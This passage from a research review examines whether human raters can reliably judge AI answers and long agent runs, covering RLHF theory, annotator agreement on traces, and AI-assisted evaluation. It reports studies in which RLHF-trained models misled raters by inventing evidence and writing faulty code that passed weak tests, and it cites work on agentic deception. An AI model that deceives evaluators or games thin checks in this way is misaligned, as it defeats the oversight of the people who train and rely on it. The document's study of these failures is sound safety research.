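The terse strategy wins 80% of the comparisons, so training selects it, even though every verdict is correct and the careful strategy has the higher mean. A better method of learning from the verdicts wouldn't solve the problem. If the careful strategy were worth only 0.5 on every task, it would lose the same eight comparisons and win the same two, but the terse strategy would then be better. The verdicts are identical in both situations, so no method that uses only the verdicts can choose correctly in both.

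The example depends on the model being unable to tell the tasks apart. If it could recognise the two traps in advance, comparisons would be enough to teach it to work carefully on those and tersely on the rest, for a mean of 0.98. For a coding agent, the assumption is plausible at the start of a job, because a request to export invoices reveals little about whether the tax code contains a trap. It becomes less plausible as the agent reads the repository.

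The general result, Theorem 3.3, applies to any starting model and any method of learning from comparisons. In every case, some assignment of values to attempts makes the trained model worse than the best achievable one by a factor of order √(number of strategies), up to a constant factor.

The proof constructs the bad case. A simplified version with 100 strategies goes as follows:

1. Divide the tasks into ten groups that the model can't tell apart, and give each group a different favourite strategy.
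2. Let the model train on all the comparisons. No group stands out, so suppose it uses each of the ten favourites a tenth of the time.
3. Choose one group and make its favourite worth 1 there and every other strategy worth 0. In the other nine groups, make all the strategies worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings.

The trained model scores 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019 per task on average. A model that always chose the important group's favourite would score 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, almost six times as much. The comparisons don't show which group matters. The loss may be smaller in real tasks, and the theorem doesn't estimate its typical size.

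Zhao and colleagues think the pattern arises with backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck its reasoning. In a small sample of problems, the vast majority of backtracks by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were unnecessary. Backtracking can still be worthwhile, because a model often can't predict which check will catch an error. Backtracking resembles a compromise candidate in voting theory, which does well overall but seldom comes first.

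To see how raters would treat backtracking, they collected pairs of correct answers to mathematics and reasoning problems, one with it and one without. They used another AI model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, in place of a human rater. It chose the answer without backtracking in 52% to 94% of cases, depending on the problems and the instructions. When they compared only the shortest answers of each kind, to reduce the effect of length, the range was 56% to 78%.

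This is suggestive, but the test included only pairs in which both answers were correct, so it left out cases where checking corrects a wrong answer. It therefore doesn't show that backtracking would lose over a whole training set. A human rater might also rate visible checking higher than Gemini did, particularly in an agent that changes files.

### Noise and numbers

Real raters are inconsistent, and their inconsistency can indicate how much better one option is than another. If a rater chooses option a by a narrow majority over many repetitions, a is probably only slightly better. The Bradley-Terry formula converts such frequencies into differences in value, which is why Lang and colleagues could assume that enough comparisons reveal G_obs exactly.

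Zhao and colleagues prove that adding Bradley-Terry noise doesn't always remove their problem, but the proof uses a different version of the formula. In their version, a rater prefers a to b with probability u(a) / (u(a) + u(b)), where u is the value of an attempt. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same 90% preference as values of 0.009 and 0.001, so we can't tell from the preference frequencies how large the difference in value is. The loss can grow in proportion to the number of strategies, because this theorem allows some tasks to matter much more than others overall.

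The usual formula, with σ, depends on the difference between the values, so it can distinguish those two cases. Zhao and colleagues accept that it can provide enough information if developers know that raters follow it. They doubt that raters' inconsistency depends so closely on the stakes in practice.

Whether training selects the terse or the careful strategy depends on β, which sets how consistent the rater is. With β = 1, a rater who follows the usual formula picks the terse attempt 52% of the time on ordinary tasks and 29% of the time on tasks with a trap. The terse strategy wins 48% of comparisons overall, so training correctly selects the careful one. With β = 10, the terse strategy wins 58%, so training selects it instead. Training raters to be more consistent, as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries, could therefore remove information about how much each choice matters.

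Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, reach a related result for users who want different things. If one person compared the same pairs many times and followed the usual formula, the choices would fully reveal that person's values. When many different users each give one comparison, even the best method can fall short of the highest average value by a factor of roughly β/2, where β measures how consistently people choose. This limit doesn't depend on the number of options. Standard RLHF can do far worse, with a loss that grows exponentially in β under the usual limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point.

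Real datasets also usually contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Even repeated comparisons could mislead. Almost everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost everyone would prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the two preferences would look equally strong. Whitfill and Slocum give their own short proof that comparisons alone can't always identify the best model, using the same kind of reasoning as the two versions of the careful strategy above.

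Asking raters for numbers is a direct remedy. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that a small number of numerical ratings keeps the loss within a constant factor. The number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. In a practical version, Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They report that this took about 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. In 401 small tests, they compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for training on plain comparisons.

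The gain is modest and takes little to achieve, but the raters were judging chat answers. To put a price on a three-hour coding run, they would need to know what its faults will cost, including any that appear later.

### What raters see and how they answer

Lang and colleagues attribute the problem to what raters see, while Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the form of the raters' answers. Fixing one of these wouldn't fix the other. Full access to the agent's computer would reveal the failed installation, but the learning method would still lack information about how much each comparison matters. Numerical ratings would provide that information, but a rater who saw only the silent log would still value it at −1.

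Each paper also leaves out the problem that the other studies. Lang and colleagues assume that choices reveal exactly how strongly a rater prefers one run over another, and Zhao and colleagues assume that raters know what each run is worth. Someone rating a long agent run is likely to face both problems.

An environment-verified reward could avoid both to the extent that its check covers what matters, since a program can inspect the installed software directly and return a score. If the check also examines only part of the result, then by the same reasoning an agent trained on it will learn to satisfy that part.

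Both proofs concern the best policy that training could find from unlimited data. Real training stops earlier and keeps the model close to its starting point, so the proofs don't establish how well RLHF works in practice. Neither paper's experiments used human raters. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't choose the way their formula assumes, though they expect this to make the problem worse. Lang and Forré cite experiments with people that support the premise that raters can approve of faulty work.

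Neither theorem includes the length of a run. The result about comparisons applies equally to one-paragraph answers, for which RLHF has been useful, so it can't explain by itself why long runs would be harder to judge. The result about limited views matters more if longer runs leave more unseen. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) assumes that they do, because inspecting an agent's actions and their consequences takes more effort as tasks grow more complex. The harm depends on how often something hidden from raters would change the verdict, and on how suspicious raters are when they find nothing wrong.

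## How well trained annotators agree when they read whole traces

Since 2025, several research teams have asked trained people to read complete traces of agent runs and record a verdict on each. Most needed reference answers for testing automatic debugging tools, and they measured agreement mainly to show that the answers were usable. But the figures are direct evidence of how people judge whole runs, which neither the early experiments nor the theory examined. In some datasets, annotators judged whether the agent accomplished the task or stayed safe throughout the run. In others, they knew that the run had failed and had to name the step where the failure began.

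### Naming the step where a run failed

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, for *LongRCA Bench*. The runs cover coding, travel planning, web browsing and other tasks. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science read the task, the full history and the result from the original benchmark's checker. They named the root step, which is the earliest step that introduced an error relevant to the failure that was still unrepaired at the end. The systems divide work among roles such as planner, executor and verifier, so the students also named the responsible role.

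For 294 of the runs, two or three students labelled each run independently, which gives 310 pairs of answers. The table shows how far apart the two chosen steps were in these pairs, with figures from an earlier practice round on 100 runs for comparison.

| Distance between the chosen steps | Practice round | Main round, all pairs | Main round, same role blamed | Main round, different roles blamed |
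|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same step | 24.7% | 40.3% | 59.0% | 3.8% |
| 1 to 5 steps | 13.2% | 10.0% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 6 to 20 steps | 15.5% | 11.6% | 8.3% | 18.1% |
| More than 20 steps | 46.6% | 38.1% | 24.4% | 64.8% |

An agreement rate of 40.3% is far above chance, since two people picking steps at random from a run of average length would match less than 1% of the time. But only 31 of the 185 pairs that named different steps chose steps within five of each other. In a third of all pairs, the students blamed different roles and chose steps a median of 42 apart, so they disagreed about what had gone wrong, not just where to mark it.

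The figures limit how accurate the students could have been. If each run has one root step, two students who name different steps can't both be right. Accuracy would be highest if every shared answer was correct and one of the two students was right in every disagreement. The average student would then have been right in 40.3% + 59.7% / 2 ≈ 70% of cases.

Annotators seem to agree more with practice. Zhang and colleagues used the first round to improve how the students searched long histories and recorded evidence, without changing the definition of a root step. Exact agreement was higher in the main round, although the runs may also have been easier.

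Two experts settled the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of 1,200 runs for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues point out that the agreement figures don't measure how accurate the final labels are. The labels can still be used to rank debugging tools. The team scored six tools on the 294 runs 10,000 times, each time picking one student's answer at random for each run, and the same tool found the most root steps every time. Labelling errors unrelated to the tools tend to average out over many runs, but this doesn't help someone who needs the right answer about a single run.

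### Short and long runs under one procedure

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to shorter and longer failed runs. Their dataset, TrajErrBench, contains 400 customer-service runs for airlines and shops, averaging 29 steps, and 86 coding runs, averaging 120. Three annotators from a pool of 20 named the critical step of each run. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.91 for the customer-service runs and 0.67 for the coding runs.

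The second figure leaves out the hardest cases. Qi and colleagues started with 110 coding runs and dropped the 24 in which no two annotators chose the same step. They report agreement only for the 86 that remained, where two annotators matched 66.7% of the time on average. Since every remaining run has at least two matching answers, agreement on a single run is either 1 (all three match) or 1/3 (only two match). An average of 0.667 means that the annotators were unanimous on about half of the 86 runs. Adding back the dropped runs, where agreement was zero, gives:

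(86 × 0.667 + 24 × 0) / 110 = 0.52

Kappa would be about the same as raw agreement, because chance agreement is close to zero with so many steps to choose from. All three annotators named the same step in about 39% of the 110 coding runs and about 87% of the customer-service runs. The paper mentions no such exclusions for the customer-service runs.

The annotators also had help from three AI models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), each of which had proposed a critical step. They saw all three proposals, the correct task specification and the details of the failure, such as which tests had failed or which database conditions the agent had not met. AI proposals can raise agreement without making the answers more accurate, because two people who follow the same suggestion will agree.

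The final labels matched the proposals in 53% to 77% of customer-service runs and in 31% to 56% of coding runs, depending on the model. No single model determined the labels, but the proposals could still have strongly influenced the annotators. To measure that influence, Qi and colleagues would have needed a group of annotators who worked without the proposals.

GPT-5.4's results suggest that the failure details may matter a lot. Its proposals matched 55.8% of the final labels on the coding runs when it had those details, and 10.5% when Qi and colleagues evaluated it on the same runs without them. The details may have helped the model find the fault, or the annotators may have moved their labels towards the proposals they saw. The evaluation without the details also cut long histories short, which would have lowered the second figure. Someone rating the three-hour invoice job would usually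 have no failing test to start from. If the company had one, it could use that test to judge the agent's work directly.

### Many errors and one origin

A failed run usually contains several mistakes. In a pilot study, Qi and colleagues took 50 failed runs, averaging 27 steps each, from two earlier benchmarks and asked three computer science undergraduates to mark every step that contained an error. All three independently marked the same 381 steps, which is 7.6 per run and more than a quarter of all steps.

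The earlier benchmarks labeled one critical error in each run. Of the other 331 errors, the agent later repaired 205, 104 persisted to the end, and no later step relied on the remaining 22. An annotator therefore has to find the errors and then follow each one forward to see what became of it. Annotators agreed less on these outcomes (kappa 0.38) than on spotting the errors (kappa 0.54), so the breakdown of the 331 is rough. Qi and colleagues say they kept a label only when all three annotators agreed, yet they report an outcome for every error, which doesn't fit with a kappa of 0.38.

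The annotator also has to decide which of the surviving errors caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that several later datasets build on. An error is decisive if replacing that one action with a correct one, and continuing correctly from there, would have made the run succeed. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. Annotators have to judge this without rerunning the agent.

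Choosing which error to label can be fairly straightforward. In one airline run, a passenger had a budget of $200 for changes to a booking. At step 13 the agent began leaving a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25 it offered business class on the outbound flight only, although the airline's policy required the same class for the whole booking. From step 33 it proposed and retried payments that could not work. The human label is step 25. The offer was impossible under the written policy, and it led to the payment problems.

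A travel-planning run in LongRCA Bench is much less clear. The agent had to plan a three-day trip for $1,200. A search returned lodging prices that weren't labeled as per night or for the whole stay. In steps 73 to 77, the agent recorded five properties and treated each nightly price as the total for two nights. It then chose the property from step 74. At the correct rate, flights and lodging alone cost $1,230.

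The reference label is step 73 because the agent first made the misreading there. An annotator could reasonably choose step 74, since only the property in that step ended up in the plan. An annotator with only the trace might find neither, because the rule that prices are nightly comes from the benchmark's documentation. Later checks repeated the mistake, and a correction to the food budget did not fix it, so the trace contains several reassuring statements about a plan that was over budget.

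Datasets also define the origin differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a second agent, whose job is to check facts, fails to notice. Under this definition, the origin is the second agent's step, because the run could still have recovered until then. Under the LongRCA rule, it is the step that introduced the false fact. Two annotators using different definitions could therefore follow their instructions perfectly and still name different steps.

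Three annotators with at least a year's experience building agent systems labelled the 220 failed runs in TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues' dataset. Before they discussed their labels, Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that also works when annotators label different subsets, was 0.72 for the component responsible for the failure and 0.64 for the step. The team divided the runs evenly among the annotators in this round but doesn't report how many runs more than one person labelled, so the figures may be based on a small number of shared runs.

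Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures. Three experts each labelled a third of the failures alone and marked between 15% and 30% of their own answers as uncertain. They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone was persuaded, so their consensus doesn't show that they would have reached the same answers independently. The dataset also leaves out most of one system's runs on one set of tasks because the logs were too long and complex to annotate, which limits what we can learn from it about long runs.

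Experts can agree on an answer that the log doesn't contain enough evidence to support. The Who&When logs record what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of the 184 cases, developers couldn't reliably tell from such logs where the failure began. On their own dataset, an AI debugging tool identified the right step in 30% of runs when it had the full record, but in only 17% without the agents' inputs and the system description. Fuller logs would reduce this problem, but having more experts read the same logs would not.

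### Verdicts on the whole run

People agree much more often about whether a run succeeded. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a simulated office computer. The tasks in its dataset, OS-RecoveryEval, take about 60 steps on average and often involve several applications. Ten graduate students read the action history and screenshots and marked each item of a task-specific rubric as passed or failed. A run counted as a success only if it passed every item.

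For three of the six agents, a second student independently judged 30% of the runs:

| Agent | Agreement on success | Kappa | Disputed share of runs that at least one student passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | 0.88 | 20% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | 0.77 | 26% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | 0.86 | 23% |

The percentages are high partly because the agents are weak. OpenCUA-72B completes only about 5% of these tasks. But kappa is also high, well above the 0.52 for steps in TrajErrBench's coding runs.

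The last column is calculated from the F1 scores that Hu and colleagues report, which measure the overlap between the runs that the two students passed. An F1 of 0.87 for OpenCUA-72B means that both students passed 0.87 / (2 − 0.87) = 77% of the runs that at least one of them passed, and they disagreed about the other 23%. The students agreed more often about the many obvious failures than about the few runs that looked like successes. This disagreement matters for training a weak agent, which has few successes to learn from.

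The runs also show why it can be easier to judge whether an agent succeeded than to find where it first went wrong. Most of the agents' mistakes were errors of perception or planning, or stopping too early or too late. They triggered no error message and typically went unnoticed for 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the last step. An annotator has to trace a failure back through those steps to find its origin, but can often judge success by checking whether the right records and files exist at the end.

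The same students marked the root step of every failed run, but Hu and colleagues give no agreement figures for those labels. Those figures would have allowed a direct comparison of the two kinds of judgement for the same people and runs.

Agreement was similarly high when annotators judged safety. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay safe during long tasks with many tools. Two annotators independently read the complete records of 216 runs and labelled each one safe, unsafe or failed for technical reasons. They agreed on 210 (97.2%). Across the whole benchmark, the three models in this sample were safe in about a third of their runs. If the sample had the same proportion of safe runs, chance agreement would be about 56% and kappa about 0.94.

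This is strong evidence that people can judge long records. The annotators had to consider the whole run, since a single unsafe action made it unsafe even if it ended well. But they also had a written criterion for each case, and checking for a specified mistake is easier than working out which of eight mistakes caused a failure. In one case, a user asks for theatre tickets for "the product leads" without naming them, and the criterion requires the agent to notice this and other ambiguities before it books anything.

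The tools in LPS-Bench were also simulations that returned prepared responses, so the agent could not change anything outside the record. For example, a command to delete a file deleted nothing. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about hidden side effects.

*AgentRewardBench* is closer to judging without a detailed rubric. Six experts on web agents reviewed 1,302 runs by four models and recorded whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. A second expert labelled GPT-4o's runs on one of the five sets of tasks and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time. If a third of those runs succeeded, kappa would be about 0.76, slightly below the range in OS-RecoveryEval.

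### When annotators agree on the wrong standard

People can disagree about what counts as success on a web task. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks where NeurIPS 2025 is taking place. An answer that omits the secondary venue in Mexico City may satisfy some users and not others. Users may also disagree about whether an agent succeeded if it reserved a table through a different website from the one they named.

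Rosset and colleagues recommend judging the outcome separately from the process, meaning how well the agent worked under the circumstances. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because the shop requires a login fails on outcome but deserves full marks for process. Two raters asked generally how well the agent did could disagree because one is judging the outcome and the other the process.

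A rubric removes much of this ambiguity, but it may be wrong. Rosset and colleagues found that language models asked to write rubrics often add requirements that the user never stated. Two careful annotators who apply such a rubric will both fail a run that misses an added requirement, even if the user would have been happy with it. High agreement is therefore good evidence that a rubric is clear, but much weaker evidence that it describes what the user wanted.

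Programs that check results can also be too strict, as in Anthropic's flight-booking test. In AgentRewardBench, the official checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. The experts agreed that 83.8% of the runs that passed were successful.

These comparisons treat the experts as correct. Some of the rejected runs may contain a fault that the program detected and the experts overlooked, but we can't tell how many from the 89.3% agreement between experts. The experts had access to the web environments when screenshots weren't enough, which makes their labels more credible than labels based on the trace alone.

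Rubrics are especially likely to omit side effects. Rubric writers can list what the agent should do, but they can't anticipate everything else it might do, such as adding a warranty to an order. Rosset and colleagues therefore go through the trace a second time to look for unrequested actions with real consequences, though this helps only if the trace shows the action.

The 89.3% agreement in AgentRewardBench covers only success, so it doesn't measure how well people agree about side effects. AI judges did very badly at recognising side effects. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported one, the experts had recorded one in about 7% of cases. When it reported repetition, the experts agreed in 78% to 93% of cases, depending on what the judge was shown. Repetition is visible in the trace, but recognising a side effect requires knowing what the user would have wanted.

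### Length, subject and help

The lowest agreement figures come from the longest runs, but these datasets can't show that length is the cause. The coding runs in TrajErrBench are four times as long as the customer-service runs, but they also require knowledge of a code repository. LongRCA Bench pools its agreement figures across five sources, whose median length ranges from 51 to 257.5 steps. LongRCA Bench also warns that the sources record steps at different levels of detail. In the travel example, five steps came from a single response by the agent. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to give the same annotators runs of different lengths on the same kind of task.

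Judging steps isn't always harder than judging outcomes. The highest kappa any of these teams reports, 0.91, is for naming the critical step in customer-service runs. Those annotators had a written company policy and a list of the conditions the agent had not met. The annotators in OS-RecoveryEval and LPS-Bench had a rubric or a criterion for each task. People seem to agree most when somebody has already written down what counts as a fault. A written standard isn't sufficient, since the annotators of the coding runs had the failing tests and still disagreed often. A failing test shows that the program is wrong, but many decisions in the run could have caused the error.

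All four datasets of step judgements contain only failed runs, and the annotators knew this. They never had to notice that something was wrong, which a rater must do first when an agent reports success. The students in LongRCA Bench also had factual summaries written by an AI model to help them navigate the history. A rater without these summaries would probably do worse.

None of these teams asked annotators to choose the better of two runs, as RLHF does. Comparing runs could be easier than naming a root step, for instance when one of two programs crashes immediately. It could also be harder than judging a single run, when both attempts look finished and differ only in a detail the rubric doesn't mention.

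In training, disagreement about root steps is mainly a problem for developers who want to reward individual steps, because rewarding the outcome doesn't require anyone to know where a failed run went wrong. The outcome figures suggest that people with a good rubric can reward runs of about 60 steps fairly consistently. But somebody has to write that rubric for every task, and an AI model may then be able to apply it instead of people. In LPS-Bench, a model applied the same criteria as the two annotators and matched their verdict on 202 of the 210 runs on which they agreed with each other.

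## Experiments on judging finished answers, with and without AI help

The annotation studies could mostly measure only whether raters agreed. To measure whether raters are right, researchers need outputs already known to be correct or faulty, which are easier to obtain for finished answers or short programs than for long runs. Experiments with such outputs provide indirect evidence about agents. If raters miss the fault in a short program, they won't find a three-hour trace easier to judge unless it contains evidence they can use, such as the output of a failed test.

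### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the outputs of two small language models before and after reinforcement learning. One model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and writing an argument for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for algorithm problems. Readers without a time limit had already determined the right answers to the questions. A program counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests for its problem, an average of 34.

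Thirty-five raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten computing or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues had started with 45 people for the answers and 20 for the programs, and dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a trial round. They paid more for correct verdicts, up to $9 for a program, and didn't reveal which version of the model had produced an output.

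Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar answers and once with a reward model fitted to general chat preferences. For code, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest unit tests.

| Task and training reward | Change in raters' approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
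|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Code, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares the same problems before and after training. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by 24 percentage points after training, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.

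The raters didn't reduce their effort. They used the full three minutes on questions, and on programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

Three minutes was too short to read one of these passages, though, which would take about 21 minutes at the pace of OpenAI's raters in the book-summary project. The raters in this experiment could only search for the relevant lines, and their verdicts were not much better than chance even before the training began.

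### How the outputs misled people

Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. After training, it argued consistently for its wrong answers. Both versions invented evidence, but raters found the trained version's inventions more convincing. In an answer about open-access journals, it invented precise figures from economic studies, and the rater cited them as a reason for agreeing. The passage was on the rater's screen, and searching it would have exposed the invention.

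The trained coding model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. They also contained fewer of the errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Raters who couldn't follow a program relied on three to five tests of their own, and some faulty programs passed them all. In one pair, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full test set and the one written after training passed 26.8%. The worse program passed the rater's tests, while the better one was laid out so clearly that its error was easy to find.

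Wen and colleagues designed the code reward, which a program computed from two easy tests, to resemble a human rater. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match), almost as closely as raters correlated with one another (0.63). True correctness correlated less closely with their verdicts, at 0.49.

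The coding result is also a warning about weak automatic checks, because a developer who rewards an agent for passing a thin test suite creates much the same incentive as a hurried rater does. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, which for code meant passing all the tests. Correctness rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less. Raters also became better at knowing when they were right about code. On questions, however, the models' arguments stayed unconvincing and often left raters unsure, so a model can improve at a task without its work becoming easier to check.

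### A dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found problems that the original paper doesn't mention. During training, the question-answering model saw only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, roughly a tenth. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these extracts didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models never saw the passage at all. A model that can't find the right answer, and isn't rewarded for finding it, can improve its score only by making its answers sound right.

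Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general chat preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at about 50%. When they used the new model and prompts with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it no longer fell while the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result.

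Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters don't have time to check long documents either. That is a fair reason to withhold the passage from the reward model, but a weaker reason to hide most of it from the model being trained, since a coding agent can normally open the files it is working on.

The critique covers the coding experiment less thoroughly. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't rerun this experiment or repeat any of the human judging. A model with 72% accuracy might still be very convincing when it is wrong.

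The critique badly weakens the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It weakens the evidence about raters less. They had the whole passage or a working program and still accepted wrong outputs, regardless of how the model had been trained. Even before reinforcement learning, they misjudged 31% of programs and more than 40% of answers.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some independent support for the claim about training. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements became more common. The study didn't test whether people could spot the misleading language.

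### Critics that find faults and invent them

One reply to Wen and colleagues is that raters need help and that developers needn't replace them. Checking a fault that somebody has pointed out is often easier than finding it, and an AI model can read far more than a person. In an early test of this idea in 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI studied AI-written critiques as an aid to human evaluators. Wen and colleagues credit them with testing the method on subtle, misleading errors, which most later work on assistance has not done.

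OpenAI followed this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that it outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone. The more real faults CriticGPT reported, the more nonexistent ones it reported too. Each false alarm takes up the rater's time, and a rater who believes one will mark down good work.

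A rater with an AI assistant can easily do worse than the assistant alone. Jain and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better at the task than the AI.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for a kind of help that avoids this problem. Their raters used online research to check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The test set contained 1,918 sentences, with reference labels from a more careful group of human raters. An AI fact-checker that searched the web matched these labels 87.7% of the time. Raters working alone matched them 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of several raters matched them 80.6% of the time.

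The fact-checker was least accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Sending only those sentences, 15% of the material, to people and leaving the rest to the fact-checker gave 89.3% accuracy overall, better than either alone.

Jain and colleagues then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. They compared the groups on the 280 difficult sentences:

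- **Search results and quoted evidence.** Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters did better when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right (79.3%, against 71.3% without help) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5%).
- **Evidence, reasoning and a verdict.** Raters reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out.
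- **Two opposing cases.** Raters who saw one full argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" did about as well as raters without help.

Quoted evidence helped because raters could assess it themselves. The quotations were guaranteed to come from the web page, though the page could still be unreliable or irrelevant. A verdict with fluent reasoning made it easy to stop checking, even though the instructions warned that the verdict might be wrong. Jain and colleagues gave the difficult sentences to raters with quoted evidence, took the majority vote, and left the other sentences to the fact-checker. Overall accuracy with this method reached 91.3%.

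The benefit of assistance didn't last. In a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full test set, up from 75.1%. Quoted evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output, with its verdict and confidence, lowered it. Practice evidently mattered at least as much as help for this task. The task was also small, yet raters took roughly two to five minutes per sentence. An agent's final report may contain dozens of sentences, in addition to files that need checking.

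### Twenty minutes and a search engine

Two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) suggest that lack of time is not the main reason raters fail when they don't know the field, and that more time would not fix the problem. The questions concerned contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI model was usually but not always right. It was right 75% of the time.

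In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, spending about seven minutes on each and questioning the model as they liked. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer the model gave. The model was wrong on one of each person's four questions, and 72 of the 192 people got that question right. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation. Forty people succeeded by drawing out contradictions or combining what they had learned from several questions.

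Half of the participants also read arguments for both options before the conversation. This had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but these participants were better at resisting the model when it was wrong, which is when a rater is most useful. This second result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, paid them at least $17.50 per question, and asked them to research each of 48 questions online for about 20 minutes. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written. For each wrong answer, experts judged that at least one point on the list was likely to steer a non-expert towards the truth.

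Participants with the lists were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, so the lists didn't help, and both groups did about as well as someone who accepted every answer unread. Both groups also became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A rater who starts by reading an agent's claim that all tests pass is in a similar position.

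Results were more encouraging in an earlier study, from 2022, by Bowman and colleagues. People who could consult a model did better than the model alone or people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants answered for themselves when they knew the subject and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That strategy works only as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

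### Two sides instead of one

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. This should help if lies are harder to defend than to expose, because the judge then only needs to follow the argument. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

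The results of debate experiments have depended on what information the debaters and the judge had. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates without full access to the information didn't help people answer reading questions. In 2023, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When debaters and judge had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

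A debate in which the debaters can read text that the judge can't resembles the task of judging a long agent run. A rater can't read the whole record, but two models can, and each can point to the lines that support its side.

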